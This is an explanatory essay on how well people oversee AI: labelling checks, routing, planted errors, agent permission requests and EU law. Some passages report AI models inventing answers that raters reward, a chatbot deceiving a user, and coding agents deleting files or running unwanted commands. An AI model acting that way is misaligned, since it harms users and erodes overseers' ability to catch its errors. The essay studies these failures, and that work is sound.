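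Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested that order separately with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. On findings where experts seldom disagree, radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's answers were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its answers from the start. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%.

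Radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's answer took no longer than the others, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. One reason may be that they gave little weight to the AI's answer once they had their own. They changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, which was 5% of the ones where they had disagreed with the AI. Since the AI alone was more accurate than they were (94% compared with 90% over all findings), they were probably wrong in many of the disagreements they ignored.

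Doctors changed their answers more readily in a later trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), in which 70 US doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. They scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that was not significant. Doctors without AI scored 75%. The doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggest that it did not always do so. To get two separate opinions, a project therefore has to hide the person's answer from the model, as well as the model's answer from the person.

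### When the AI gradually fails

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each sound. The other half classified the sound, saw the AI's answer and then classified it again.

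Everyone read that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing. But the researchers had edited its answers so that 90% were right in the first block of ten sounds, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the picture with each sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not help, as participants who did so scored 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the answer first. Scores varied widely within each group of 24, and the 95% range for this 13-point gap is about −2 to 27 points, so deciding first may not have made people worse.

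The participants who decided first detected murmurs about as accurately on their own in the last block as in the first, but they then abandoned some of their right answers. There were only two possible answers, and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so every change to match it turned a right answer into a wrong one. Participants' confidence in their own first answers also fell over the session. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that they doubted themselves instead of the AI because they had read that it was 96% accurate. Only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly.

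A real system would seldom drop from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. The blocks also always came in the same order, so fatigue or practice may have affected the result. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a similar result from a study of 373 people, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

In the heart-sound trial, people's answers before seeing the AI's were better than their final ones. A project can keep this benefit by not letting people revise their own answers after seeing the AI's. Duolingo's language experts did roughly this in *WhoSaidIt*. One annotator per language judged the texts, then a senior expert reviewed a selection of the cases where the annotator and the model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The team did not compare this order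 with any other, so how much it improved the labels is unknown.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

A checker who has to inspect 1,000 photographs may not have time to look properly at each. If the software sends only those with doubtful labels, the checker has more time for each and cannot change correct labels to wrong ones among the rest. Human validation depends on the checker having enough time and on the checker's own errors not cancelling the gain, and this arrangement helps with both.

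As in the injury survey, labels whose confidence is above a threshold go into the file without human review. The Bureau of Labor Statistics chooses the threshold using cases with known answers. It scores the mix of software and human codes that each threshold would produce and keeps the one with the best overall quality.

Suppose the model assigns high confidence to 850 of the 1,000 photographs and mislabels 30 of those 850. The other 150 contain its remaining 70 errors. If a person checks only those 150, corrects half the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the right labels, about 37 errors would remain among them. The 30 unchecked errors would bring the total to 67. Checking all 1,000 photographs at the same rates would leave 68. With the inspection and repair times from the earlier example, the shorter check takes about 45 minutes instead of nearly four hours.

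The 30 errors that nobody saw may be the ones that matter most for training. If the model has learned to call grey malamutes "husky", it may do so with high confidence, and checkers will see few or none of those photographs. Judging by their corrections, the model will then seem to fail only on blurred pictures and unusual breeds.

#### How well routing has worked

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this arrangement on fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users, and asked crowd workers and an AI whether each was accurate. The AI, which could search the web, judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid judgements that matched the most common one. If that share was 62% or less, the decision went to the crowd workers, who had not seen the AI's answer.

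| Who decided | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 uncertain sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% right | 60.5% right |
| Majority of crowd workers | 80.6% right | 71.3% right |
| AI, with crowd workers deciding the uncertain ones | 89.3% right | 71.3% right |

Crowd workers were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the sentences it was unsure of, so combining the two corrected about 30 sentences. The AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it was confident about, and these mistakes made up about 60% of the remaining errors. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

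Routing fails if people and the model find the same items difficult. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and crowd workers on questions that involved expert knowledge, long texts or detecting deception. Sending people the questions the model was unsure of raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of questions, which limited the possible gain. The model was also about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. On a set of questions chosen because the model was least sure of them, people working alone got 28.4% right and the model got 37.7%.

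A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found no average benefit. It tested several routing rules in 260 combinations of task, confidence measure, model and type of human answer. Even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers picked the best rule after seeing the test results, so a project that had to choose in advance would probably do somewhat worse. All three studies relied on crowd workers, and specialists might add more on questions within their field.

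#### What the remaining cases are like

The threshold also raises the share of wrong labels the checker sees. In the photograph example, 47% of the labels sent to the checker are wrong, compared with 10% of all labels, so the checker has less reason to expect every label to be right. With errors this common, the suspicious checker from the earlier comparison does better than the cautious one, leaving about 23 errors among the 150 labels instead of 37.

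On the other hand, the checker no longer sees the easy cases, which provide breaks and show what a typical husky looks like. Easy cases also show how reliable the model usually is, so a checker who sees only its doubtful answers may come to underrate it.

The share of cases left to people can also change suddenly. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, software assigned 90% of occupation codes automatically in the 2019 injury survey but only 65% in 2020, so the share left to people rose from 10% to 35%.

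If nearly half the suggestions are wrong, there is less reason to show them. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested this with real data from wildlife conservation. People were significantly more accurate when they knew that the AI had passed the case on to them but did not see its prediction. Labelling the 150 photographs without seeing the AI's predictions would take about 75 minutes, much less time than checking all 1,000.

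### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

A model can help a checker without giving an answer. For a photograph of a dog, the software could enlarge the head and tail and show them beside pictures of a husky and a malamute, leaving the checker to decide the breed. Like having the checker decide before seeing the prediction, this helps keep the prediction from swaying the checker, but here the checker gets help before forming an opinion.

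Jain and colleagues took sentences their AI was unsure of and varied the help people got in checking them. The AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Because it produced these parts separately, the researchers could show people some and hide the rest. They divided crowd workers into ten groups. One group got no help, and the others saw different combinations of search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores.

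Of the nine kinds of help, only search results with quotations and nothing else made people significantly more accurate on the 280 uncertain sentences. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, so the evidence did no measurable harm.

People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right, reaching 86% accuracy, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and adding a confidence score did not solve the problem. Another group saw two full arguments, one for each verdict. The arguments didn't help when the AI was right or hurt when it was wrong, perhaps because people ignored both.

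Evidence may help most when people can check it quickly. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. A short quotation that settles the question meets this condition, but a page of reasoning may take longer to check than the original sentence.

Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, as a middle option between presenting evidence and giving a single verdict. On the questions where the model's confidence was lowest, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of this gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, and accuracy did not improve significantly on those it had got wrong. People may have treated the two answers as a short multiple-choice list and tended to pick the one the model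 rated more likely.

#### Gains that faded with practice

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings of each uncertain sentence from people who saw the evidence, and used the majority rating. With the AI deciding the rest, accuracy over all 1,918 sentences was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the crowd workers had no help.

Practice may explain part of that gain. The unaided ratings came from the first round of the study, and people from earlier rounds could return for the later one. In a further round, the pool of crowd workers had an unaided individual accuracy of 82.7% over all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. The combination of AI and unaided people now reached 90.3%.

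In that round, the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences. The full output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence score, made people significantly less accurate than having no help. A project that tests its interface on newcomers may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

Evidence also takes time to read, and people who saw it rated about 15 sentences an hour. It can still mislead, because the model selects what to show. The paragraph after a genuine quotation may contradict it, and an enlarged picture of one dog won't show a second dog behind the sofa.

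### Planting items with known answers

A labelling project can test whether its checkers are attentive and skilled enough to notice errors by adding photographs with deliberately wrong labels to their queue. Airports test security screeners in the same way, with software that occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and afterwards tells the screener whether they caught it.

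Kothari, Chandramouli and colleagues (2026) note in *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* that the annotation tool CVAT has a "Honeypot" mode that mixes test items into the normal work, though its documentation does not explain when to use it. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound trial, Neely (2026) urges companies that rely on human review to plant known errors and measure how many their reviewers catch.

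Suppose a project adds 50 photographs with wrong labels to its 1,000 and the checker catches 35. The estimated catch rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. If the checker also caught 70 of the model's own errors, the model probably made about 100 (70 divided by 0.7), so about 30 remain. Given the margin of error, the number remaining could be from 14 to 53. Planting 200 errors instead of 50 would halve the margin but take four times as long.

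The accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic the planted errors are. A poodle labelled "wolf" is much easier to spot than a malamute labelled "husky". In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a test using only typing errors would have greatly overstated how well people caught figures that broke a reporting rule. The best source is the model's own past mistakes, provided that someone found them without relying on the checkers, because any errors the checkers caught earlier are ones they can spot.

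A project also needs planted photographs with correct labels, because a checker who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Overcorrection is harder to measure because it is rare. If a checker wrongly changes 2% of correct labels, a sample of 200 would include about four such changes, and the estimated rate would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. Afterwards, the project has to restore the correct labels of all planted items, or the errors that checkers missed will enter the file.

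Kothari and colleagues give a formula for work that passes through two people in turn. If the model gets a share e of the labels wrong, the annotator catches a share a of those errors and the reviewer catches a share r of what is left, the final share of errors is:

e × (1 − a) × (1 − r)

If an annotator and a reviewer each catch 70% of errors, 9 of every 100 should get past both, assuming the annotator's misses are no harder for the reviewer to see than other errors. Planting errors before the annotator starts would test that assumption. If 20 of 100 planted errors got past both, the reviewer would have caught only 10 of the 30 that the annotator missed, which would suggest that the two overlook the same errors.

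#### Keeping errors from becoming too rare

Planted errors can also counter the effect of errors being rare. If a model makes ten errors in 1,000 photographs, adding 100 photographs with planted errors raises the share of wrong labels from 1% to 10%. A checker who finds out which planted errors they missed also learns that errors do occur.

Too much suspicion can add errors, however. As calculated earlier, a checker who tries to minimise total errors when only ten labels are wrong catches about one of them and wrongly changes almost no right labels. If planted errors lead the same checker to act as though one label in ten were wrong, the checker will catch about five of the ten real errors but wrongly change about 20 right labels. The file will then have about 25 errors, compared with ten before the check.

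In this example, planting errors is worthwhile only if missing an error does at least about five times as much harm as changing a correct label to a wrong one. Airport screening easily meets that condition. For dog breeds, it would be better to plant just enough errors to measure how often people catch them, or to have a second person confirm every correction.

### Labelling a random sample blind

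A project can also directly estimate how many of its confirmed labels are wrong by drawing a random sample of them, asking people to label those photographs without seeing the existing labels, and comparing the answers. This works however attentive or skilled the original checkers were, and however much the prediction swayed them, because the comparison measures the combined effect of all three.

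If 20 of 400 confirmed labels prove wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, give or take about 2 points. For a share p of wrong labels in a sample of n, the 95% margin is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.05 and n = 400, this gives a margin of 2.1 percentage points. For a file of 10,000 confirmed labels, the estimate would be 500 wrong labels, and the true number would probably lie between 300 and 700. At 30 seconds each, the 400 blind labels take a little over three hours. The same sample would give nearly the same margin for a file of a million labels, so the check takes a smaller share of the total work as the file grows. Halving the margin would take 1,600 blind labels.

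The sample has to include unchecked labels that the model was confident about, since no other arrangement described here covers them. It also has to be random, because estimating the error rate from photographs where people's labels differ from the model's would greatly overstate it, though those photographs are useful for finding mistakes.

Some of the mismatches will be mistakes in the blind labels. If the people labelling the sample mislabel 3% of the photographs whose confirmed label is right, they will add about 11 false alarms to the 20 real errors, and the error rate will appear to be nearly 8%. A third person therefore has to settle the mismatches, ideally without knowing where each label came from. Errors that the blind label repeats will still go unnoticed. If the project wants every dog in the picture, the people labelling the sample have to search for dogs, not just name the one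 in the box.

An overall error rate can hide errors concentrated in one class. If grey malamutes make up 2% of the file, a sample of 400 contains only about eight of them. A project that suspects a repeated error in one class can sample that class separately.

People can also check random samples instead of every case. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes Price's proposal for medical AI that works with little supervision from doctors, in which experts would audit random samples of its work over time. Repeating the audit matters because a model that was accurate last year may do worse on new patients or after an update. But checking a sample corrects only the errors in that sample, so in the example the project would fix 20 wrong labels and leave about 480 in the file. That may be acceptable for training data, but not if each error is a patient's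 wrong diagnosis.

### Correcting a total with a few blind labels

Many projects need only a total or a share, not a correct label for every item. A health department may want to know what share of 10,000 comments mention side effects. A model can label them all but may be biased, while people can label only some. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, combines the two. It estimates the model's bias from a sample that people labeled without seeing the model's answers, then subtracts that bias from the model's overall estimate.

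Suppose the model marks 30% of the 10,000 comments as positive. People label a random 500 blind and mark 24% as positive. On the same 500, the model marks 29%. It therefore marks 5 points too many, and the corrected estimate is:

30% + (24% − 29%) = 25%

The 24% that people found in the sample is also a fair estimate alone. But the model labeled 29% of the sample positive, compared with 30% of the whole collection, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few positives. The method adjusts for this by raising the estimate to 25%.

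The main benefit is a smaller margin of error. Suppose the model and the people disagree on 45 of the 500 comments. Only the model marks 35 of these as positive, and only the people mark the other ten as positive. The margin is then about 2.7 points, compared with 3.7 for the blind labels alone. Without the model, the department would need about 930 blind labels to get the same margin.

The saving depends on how closely the model's labels match the people's. If they differed on 155 of the 500 comments, 90 in one direction and 65 in the other, the estimate would still be 25%, but the margin would grow to about 4.9 points. The department would then do better to ignore the model. In this example, the model stops being useful once its labels differ from the people's on more than about 17% of comments.

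With this method, a bad model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the sample is random and the people's labels are right. If people saw the model's answers first and marked 27% as positive instead of 24%, the corrected estimate would be 28%, and the calculated margin would not reflect this bias.

The same arithmetic works on confirmed labels. If checkers had reviewed all 10,000 comments and left 27% marked as positive, the department could correct that figure by comparing their labels with the blind ones on the 500. Checking every comment would be worth the extra work only if the confirmed labels matched the blind ones much more closely than the model's did.

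## Human approval of AI answers and actions

A wrong label does no harm until someone uses it, so a project can look for wrong labels months after people confirmed them. An AI agent runs commands, edits files or sends messages, and its mistakes can do harm as soon as a person approves the action. Suppose the owner of the 1,000 photographs asks an agent to delete the duplicates. The agent asks permission to run a script, the owner clicks "approve", and the script also deletes 40 photographs that only looked like duplicates.

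### Harder to check and harder to agree on

Checking the image label "husky" means comparing one word with one picture, but a long answer from a language model may contain dozens of claims, each with its own source to look up. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that such output often has no single correct version to compare it with. Someone supervising an agent also has to follow its plans, tool choices and intermediate results, which appear faster than people can review them.

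In code review, programmers read a change before it joins the main program. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI assistants made individual coding tasks more than 50% faster. In other research it cites, AI-written changes needed more rounds of review than human-written ones, so some of the work moved from the writer to the reviewer. Reviewers who used AI reported more minor problems, but not a greater number of serious ones.

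People can also trust a program too readily because it runs without errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers supervising coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. The developers also assumed that an agent would follow its plan.

Careful people may also disagree about whether an action is acceptable. If an agent deletes one of two nearly identical photos of a dog, one owner might be glad and another upset. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged which of 125 agent actions were risky, and their kappa was 0.52, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A catch rate for permission requests therefore depends on whose idea of risk it uses.

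The owner's click also gives permission, which confirming "husky" does not. Only the owner can say whether they want the second shot, so they are a better judge of that than any model.

### When ratings train the model

Companies use people's judgements of AI answers both to check the answers and to train models. In a common method, raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices and gives each answer a score. Training then adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher. An answer that contains an error can therefore score well if raters tend to miss that kind of error.

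Suppose the main model cannot answer a question. It can produce either an admission of this or an invented answer. Raters spot the invention 40% of the time and then prefer the admission. The other 60% of the time they prefer the invention, because it looks more useful. Reward models often assume that:

chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the two answers' scores. When raters prefer the invented answer 60% of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, so training makes invented answers more common. If raters had spotted 60% of the inventions, the admission would have scored higher. As with the grey malamutes, catching a repeated error in a large minority of cases may not stop the next model from learning it. Real training also uses many kinds of question and other signals, so the result is seldom this clear-cut.

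Mitchell and colleagues describe how the same thing could happen with agents. A tired user approves plans that are fluent and easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as successes, training favours plans that discourage scrutiny, and later users look even less closely. They present this loop as a possibility and have not observed it. As a remedy, they propose auditing approvals against an independent measure of how well people are checking, which could come from planted errors or blind samples.

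### Judging AI output with an AI's help

Shi and colleagues, whose routing rules brought no average benefit, also measured how AI help changes which errors people catch. Their 416 crowd workers gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions. Three workers answered each question in each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. Many tasks resembled real oversight work, such as deciding whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a plan.

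In one condition, workers had no help. In another, they saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, shown in random order, each with a short argument. The table divides the questions by whether Sonnet got them right when it answered alone.

| Questions | People without help | People with Sonnet's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,957 | 62.5% right | 61.7% right |
| Sonnet alone was right | About 76% right | About 84% right |
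| Sonnet alone was wrong | 36.7% right | 20.6% right |

Sonnet alone was wrong on roughly 1,370 questions. People without help answered about 500 of these correctly, while people who saw Sonnet's candidate answers got about 280 right. Overall accuracy barely changed because people who saw the candidates did better on the questions Sonnet got right, where an overseer has nothing to correct.

In the remaining condition, Google's Gemini split each question into steps, filled in the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the worker. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions that Gemini alone got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Workers may have had little left to do, since Gemini had filled in 96% of the steps on one set of questions.

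The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% is large, but it doesn't measure exactly how often people resisted bad advice. Shi and colleagues sorted the questions by the answers Sonnet gave alone, which could differ from the candidate answers workers saw. On two sets of factual questions, Sonnet could search the web when answering alone but not when helping workers. The conditions also ran as separate studies, with no record of random assignment, so differences between the groups of workers may explain part of the fall.

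Other results from the study make it more likely that the AI influenced workers. On questions about deception, when Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, workers who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time, although they could not see Sonnet's ranking. In one conversation, a chatbot gave a user an answer that assumed he was male, then told him it had no information about his gender. All three unaided workers recognised the second message as deceptive, but two of the three who saw Sonnet's candidates accepted Sonnet's argument that it was truthful.

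Judging the robot plans is the task most like answering a permission request. For one group of unsafe plans, unaided people gave the right answer 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for people with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% for people with Gemini's steps. People with Sonnet's candidates were therefore wrong about these plans nearly twice as often as unaided people. Accuracy on safe plans rose, so people may simply have become more willing to approve.

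People who notice an AI's errors do not necessarily trust it less. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some participants got no feedback on their answers and used an assistant that made false claims. They were harder to persuade than participants whose assistant made true claims, but in the final trial they trusted their assistant just as much. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. A user may therefore reject three bad suggestions and still trust the assistant as much as before.

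### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Agents can ask for permission many times an hour. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Mitchell and colleagues call the result *approval fatigue*, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The requests can also be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking them, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. The owner of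 the photographs had the same problem, because the request named a script but not the 40 pictures it would delete.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. These figures alone do not show that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if only three in 100 were unwanted.

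Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

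Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could the rarity of dangerous commands, because a tester who reached the fiftieth request had seen only harmless ones.

Anthropic sells the product and had an interest in showing that the automated check works. The testers also risked little, because they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. People protecting their own files might catch more. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is far below the 50% that Statistics Sweden assumed for its clerks.

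### Fewer and weightier requests

One response is to ask people for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions, lets low-risk ones through and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do.

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a day, four of them dangerous. A user who sees them all and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones will stop about one every two days. Now suppose rules select only ten requests for the user to review, including three of the four dangerous ones. The user will stop more dangerous actions than before if they catch more than about 18% of the ones they see. The fourth will always go through because the user never sees it, so the benefit depends on the rules as well as on the user's attention.

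Users seem to examine larger decisions more carefully. Anthropic found that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People can reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors. It does show that the same users don't approve everything automatically.

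Mitchell and colleagues also suggest showing a finished unit of work as one batch, so that the user can judge related actions together, and letting software handle anything that takes no judgement. They want whoever approves an action to have nothing to gain from approving it. They also consider tracking how quickly people approve, but warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adjust their speed to score well instead of checking better. They argue for these measures but do not test them.

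Another option is to make the action reversible. If the agent moved the suspected duplicates to a folder for 30 days, the owner could check a random sample before losing anything. Checking after the agent acted would then be useful, as it is for labels.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Claude Code's users have adapted partly by turning off permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with these checks disabled.

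#### Letting software approve

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Auto mode lets most actions proceed. When it blocks one, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

The automated check also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what a user wanted. Because the second sample was so small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 27%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to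 let it overwrite the project's history. It is worth asking the user, who knows whether they agreed.

Evidence from real use also favours the automated check, though less conclusively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

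### What approval gates do stop

Human approval prevents some harm. Some of the 52 unwanted actions in Anthropic's test came from sessions in which an employee had refused permission. The 143 commands that testers blocked in the experiment would have run if nothing else had stopped them. For a user with no automated check, stopping one dangerous command in seven is better than stopping none, as long as the approval requests don't create a false sense of safety.

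In the same experiment, human review added little to the automated check. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and testers blocked only six of those. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, or one more command stopped in every 175. That could still make human review worthwhile before deleting a company's database, but not before every change to a file. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

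People can add more where they are better than the model at judging danger. In one group of household tasks, Shi and colleagues found 48 unsafe tasks that unaided people refused and Sonnet accepted, and only two that Sonnet refused and people accepted.

Court review of default judgments is the clearest counterexample to the average result in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, where adding a person to a better AI made results worse. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who did not respond to a lawsuit, and a reviewer has to check that the claim meets a set of legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), the AI was more accurate than unaided people on every requirement, but people using the AI generally did better than either alone and caught most of its mistakes. One likely reason is that the reviewers judged one requirement at a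 time, which is a much narrower task than judging whether an unfamiliar script is safe.

### What the law asks of the person

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them. In the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, those people must be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, to monitor its operation, and to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

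These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law delayed them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in fields such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

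Concern about automation bias extends beyond Europe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), guided by more than 100 experts, treats it as one of the risks to human autonomy but makes no specific policy recommendations.

Making people aware of automation bias may do little to reduce it. In the tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI had little effect on how many they accepted. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts most of the burden on the companies that provide AI systems and does too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias. It also finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce. It is much easier for a regulator to check whether a manual contains a warning than whether an employee with 300 cases to approve remembers it.

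Article 14 has a more specific rule for systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people must separately verify and confirm it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. This prevents one person from merely countersigning the other's decision. But both start from the system's match, so each performs what Lyberg calls a dependent check. A convincing false match could therefore mislead them both.

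Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, with some exceptions. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each decision, so EU data protection authorities say in their guidance that the human involvement must be meaningful. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data.

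Suppose a bank's software rejects 1,000 loan applications and an employee approves every rejection without opening the files. Under this guidance, the decisions still count as solely automated. They may not count as solely automated if the employee reads each file and agrees all 1,000 times. The bank's records could look identical in both cases, so it would need other evidence of review, such as the time spent on each file or the share of planted errors that the employee caught.

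In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even when a person makes the final decision.

### Who answers for an approved mistake

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm as well as fail, because they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the official who has the final say, and it can blame that official if something goes wrong.

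An earlier experiment shows why Green doubts the safeguard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how Green and Chen gave people case files on defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make decisions more accurate, and under some conditions it widened the racial gap in them.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency adopted the system.

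Defenders of human oversight can reply that much of the discouraging evidence concerns predictions about the future, which nobody can check when deciding. The reviewers of default judgments, who had a document to consult, did much better. An official who is poor at spotting statistical errors can also still hear an appeal or notice a circumstance that the software cannot record. These replies justify human involvement in particular jobs, but an agency still needs Green's test to find out whether its job is one of them.

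Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to how automation had shaped their skills and their task, a problem Bainbridge had described in 1983.

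The developer decides what a permission request shows and how often it appears, but the log records that the user clicked "approve". Mitchell and colleagues write that users now bear almost all of the burden of overseeing agents but largely lack the tools to do it well.

There are still good reasons to keep a named person responsible. Someone who expects to answer for a decision may examine it more carefully, and anyone it harms needs someone to complain to. Users also make real choices, and a programmer who turns off every permission check to save time bears some responsibility for what the agent then deletes. The developer can also be at fault for the same loss.

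A fairer rule would match responsibility to control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, which assigns responsibility for a system's behaviour to a person who understood the system and could influence it. The owner of the photographs could influence the script by refusing permission, but the request gave only the script's name, so the owner could not tell from it what the script would do. Most of the responsibility for the 40 lost pictures would then lie with whoever designed the request. If the request had shown the 40 pictures, blaming the owner for approving it would be fairer, and the owner would have been more likely to refuse.
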